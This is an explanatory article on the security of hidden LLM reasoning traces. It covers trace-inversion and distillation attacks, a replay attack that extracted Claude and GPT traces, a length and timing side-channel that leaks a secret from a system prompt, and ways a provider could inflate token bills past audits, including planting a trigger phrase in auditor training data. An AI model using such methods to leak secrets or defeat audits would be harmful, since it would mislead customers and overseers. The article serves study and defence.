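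They tested something like this by attacking DeepSeek-R1 with a weaker version of R1 as the surrogate. Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench before this training. Training directly on the surrogate's traces lowered its score to 19.7%, while training on rebuilt traces raised it to 36.3% and training on R1's real traces raised it to 43.7%. The rebuilt traces therefore gave about half the improvement that the real ones did. Evidently, a weak surrogate can teach a model what reasoning looks like even when the surrogate's own reasoning is too poor to learn mathematics from.

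Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173. In a separate comparison, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 prompts to 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000.

### What happens after reinforcement learning

A company copying a rival's model would probably go on to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

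This matters because a student can learn something that its ordinary score doesn't show. Suppose the student solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. Its score on that problem is about zero, but if the attempts are independent, it has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries. Reinforcement learning can build on those rare successes, but it can't start without any. Researchers call the limit of what a model can solve in many attempts its reasoning boundary.

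In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a small Qwen model had a clearly higher reasoning boundary after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces than before. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone remained limited by what the original model could already do. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* concludes from a similar comparison that a defence should be judged by the student model's reasoning boundary as well as its ordinary score.

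Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tried a cruder attack than trace inversion. They gave summaries and answers to a small off-the-shelf model and asked it to expand the summaries. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on the expanded summaries, first directly and then with reinforcement learning. Their first test targeted an open model, so they could compare the expanded summaries with its real traces.

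| Training before reinforcement learning | GSM8K (easier) | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Real traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

The expanded summaries worked about as well as the real traces on the two harder sets, but on the easier set the student did worse with them than with reinforcement learning alone. A second round of training reversed that loss, but the real traces then worked slightly better on the harder problems.

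The researchers found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They also attacked Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no real Gemini traces for comparison. Panfilov and colleagues had argued in August that real reasoning traces make copying substantially more effective. This later study, which shares an author with theirs, suggests that the advantage can nearly disappear after the student model is trained further.

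That conclusion comes from testing one 3-billion-parameter student model on mathematics only. When the researchers used Qwen2.5 students instead, first training them on real or expanded traces made no difference to their performance after reinforcement learning. A large company training a large model on programming tasks might get quite different results.

Javaheri and colleagues obtained the real Claude and GPT traces by using a variant of the replay attack through Microsoft's Azure. The attack still worked there when they wrote their paper in September 2026, so the August fixes had not reached every platform that offered these models. The researchers reported the gap to Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft before submitting the paper.

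### Withholding the summaries

A provider could make inversion harder by returning no summaries. In the GPT-5.4 mini test, removing them cut Qwen's MATH500 score from 76.0% to 71.8%, almost the same as its score with no training. Its JEEBench score stayed high at 41.6%, but the inversion model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so R1 may account for some of that score.

In the more informative test, which used the weaker surrogate, removing the summaries lowered Qwen's JEEBench score from 36.3% to 29.7%, barely above its original 28.3%. This suggests that summaries provide most of the benefit when the attacker has no strong open model to learn from.

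Javaheri and colleagues also found no benefit when their expanding model worked without summaries. But in that test the model apparently had neither the summaries nor the target's answers and solved the problems by itself, so the result doesn't show what withholding only the summaries would do.

Anthropic's recent models leave the summaries out by default, but any developer can turn them on. To stop a competitor from collecting them, a provider would have to withhold them from customers generally or restrict access, as OpenAI does with its verification requirement. Honest customers would then lose their only readable account of the reasoning, and the answers would still contain steps useful to a competitor. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a provider can't shorten for a competitor without also spoiling it for a researcher.

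A provider could instead alter its model's text so that student models learn badly from it. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, at a strength that reduced the original model's accuracy by 30%. A small Qwen student's average score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 41.3%. A student trained on unaltered text scored 40.6%.

The comparison is weaker evidence against altering the text than it appears, because reinforcement learning alone gave 40.3%, so even the unaltered text had hardly helped. With Llama-3.2-3B, the altered text did lower the student's score after reinforcement learning, at 21.4% against 27.9%. The stronger objection is that paying customers would also receive the degraded text.

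### What the length of the reasoning can reveal

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green extracted a secret from the amount of reasoning a model produced. He put one byte (eight binary digits) in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then asked the model to reason about one digit at a time, doing an easy calculation if the digit was 0 and a long checksum if it was 1. The model could do this without breaking its instructions because the visible reply was the same in both cases, but a 1 produced much more reasoning.

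He ran 80 trials, ten for each digit, and used the size of the encrypted block to tell long reasoning from short. Response time gave a very similar signal, and someone using a chat application can measure it even though they may never see the block or the token count. That user is also the likelier attacker here, since the developer who sees the counts wrote the instructions and already knows the secret in them.

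At ten trials per digit, a 16-character password would take 1,280 requests. If the two groups of responses are far enough apart, one trial per digit would be enough, which brings the total down to 128. Either number is practical if the application doesn't limit requests.

However, Green designed both the secret and the test, and he called the checksum task absurd. He presented the results as charts and gave no error rate. The attacker also needs trial runs to learn what counts as long, and a model that will comply with the request. When Green tried to extract the companies' own hidden instructions, he found that the APIs had none, and the models invented plausible ones. He did not try the ChatGPT or Claude websites, which have such instructions.

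The length of a model's output can reveal something about the content of a private request, even when nobody steers the model. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an earlier attack that estimates the number of output tokens from the total response time, then uses the estimate to guess the language of the reply. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), researchers ran a program on the same server as a language model and timed the program's access to the shared memory. From these timings, they could estimate the length of each output and infer whether the model had refused a request. An ordinary API customer has no such access to the provider's servers.

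Natural reasoning is a noisier signal than Green's test, because its length also depends on the model's settings. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a median of 175 reasoning tokens in one of Javaheri and colleagues' experiments and 430 when they set its effort to the maximum. An observer who doesn't know the setting can't easily tell whether long reasoning comes from a hard question or a high effort setting.

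Other timing leaks need different defences. If a server has recently processed the same text, it can reuse part of the work and reply faster, so an attacker can test guesses about another customer's prompt by timing the replies. *Mirage* (2026) presents a defence that removes this difference in speed, but it explicitly excludes leaks through the number of tokens.

### Padding, rounding and delays

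A provider could hide the length of the reasoning by padding each trace with meaningless text before encrypting it. The server would remove the padding after decryption, so the model would never process it. If the provider rounded every trace up to the next power of two, traces of 1,100 and 1,900 tokens would both appear to be 2,048 tokens long. An attacker like Green could still get around this by choosing a calculation long enough to push the trace into a larger size.

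Making all blocks the same size would prevent that but be wasteful. At about four characters per token, a block with room for 64,000 tokens takes up 256 kilobytes. An agent that makes 100 requests and resends its history each time would send 4,950 blocks, or about 1.3 gigabytes, even if it had hardly reasoned.

Padding alone doesn't obscure the reported token count. OpenAI already makes that count slightly less precise for GPT-5 mini. Javaheri and colleagues found that its reasoning counts were multiples of 64 as of September 2026. At GPT-6 Astra's price, 64 tokens cost about a third of a cent, so rounding this much hardly affects anyone's ability to check a bill, but it also wouldn't hide the difference between an easy sum and a long checksum. Rounding to multiples of 4,096 would hide more, but each step would be worth about 20 cents.

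Customers would probably lose more from very coarse counts than they would gain in security. In Green's example, the counts go to the developer, who already knows the secret. An application can withhold the counts from its users.

Response times are harder to hide. If every reply arrived after exactly one minute, the time would reveal nothing about any reasoning shorter than that, but people would wait a minute for the simplest answer. Random delays are less annoying and less effective, because an attacker can repeat the request and take an average. The remaining uncertainty is

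standard error = σ / √*n*

where σ is the spread of the delays and *n* is the number of attempts. With a spread of 10 seconds, 100 attempts reduce the uncertainty to 1 second, which is enough to detect a 5-second difference. The provider would have slowed down every honest customer in order to make the attacker send more requests.

Green thinks models may have to check whether they should reason about a secret before they start, but he notes that this check often requires reasoning too. Developers can protect a secret more reliably by keeping it out of the model's instructions. If an application needs a password to open a database, its code can supply the password without showing it to the model.

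### Checking the bill for hidden reasoning

Exact counts are useful only if they are true. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it token inflation when a provider raises the number of hidden tokens to increase the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The provider could report a false number or have the model produce pointless reasoning. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect this, but *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could get around three of them.

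*CoIn* (2025) relies on an independent auditor. The provider divides the hidden trace into pieces and commits to them with a Merkle tree, so it can't change them afterwards. The auditor then checks whether a sample of the pieces relates sensibly to the answer. Hoque and colleagues passed this audit by repeating the same genuine reasoning. On average, they could inflate the reasoning token count by 1,469%, which would turn a $100 reasoning charge into about $1,569. If the auditor rejected exact duplicates, they could add a few tokens to each copy and still inflate the count by 687% on average.

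The Merkle tree proves that the provider has not changed the pieces since committing to them, but it can't prove that the model wrote them while answering the customer.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes PALACE, a system that predicts how much reasoning a question and answer should have needed and flags bills that are far from the prediction. However, the provider can inflate the prediction because it writes the answer. When Hoque and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to be longer, the prediction rose by 30% on average, although the hidden reasoning was the same. The provider also supplies data for training the auditor. The researchers raised the predictions by 247% by planting false counts in that data, along with a phrase that would later trigger inflated predictions.

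Publishing the reasoning would not settle the matter either. The same text can divide into tokens in different ways, so a provider could claim that a word took two tokens when the model had produced it as one. A third audit compares the reported counts with estimates from the visible text and looks for a pattern of overcharging across many requests. Hoque and colleagues defeated it by adding 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and subtracting 41 from each of the others. For every ten requests, this adds 9,631 tokens to the bill:

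10,000 − 9 × 41 = 9,631

Over 1,000 requests, the total was 50.85% too high, and the audit didn't flag it. Hoque and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also look for suspicious undercharging, though it would have to avoid accusing honest providers.

These experiments used public collections of reasoning and a provider that set out to cheat, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google inflates its counts. The best evidence against inflation comes from the replay attack, which let Javaheri and colleagues compare the length of the extracted text with the reported count, a check ordinary customers can't make. The two matched for more than 99% of the extracted GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces, to within 64 tokens for GPT and about 1% for Claude.

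A better long-term solution may be trusted hardware that counts the tokens and signs a receipt. For visible text, this would remove any doubt about how the provider had divided it into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the provider could still feed padding to the counter, so the hardware would have to verify that the model had generated the tokens. Cryptographic proofs could in principle do the same. Hoque and colleagues discuss these options but didn't build them, and the cost of running them at scale is still unknown.

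For now, the length of the encrypted block offers a rough check on the bill. In the disputed chess-move bill described earlier, OpenAI's two counters gave different token counts. At four characters per token, the lower count would mean about 84 kilobytes of reasoning and the higher one almost 1.9 megabytes, so a customer with the block could easily see which was closer. This check could expose a billing error but not deliberate fraud, since a dishonest provider could pad the block to match the bill. It would also stop working if an honest provider padded its blocks to hide their length.
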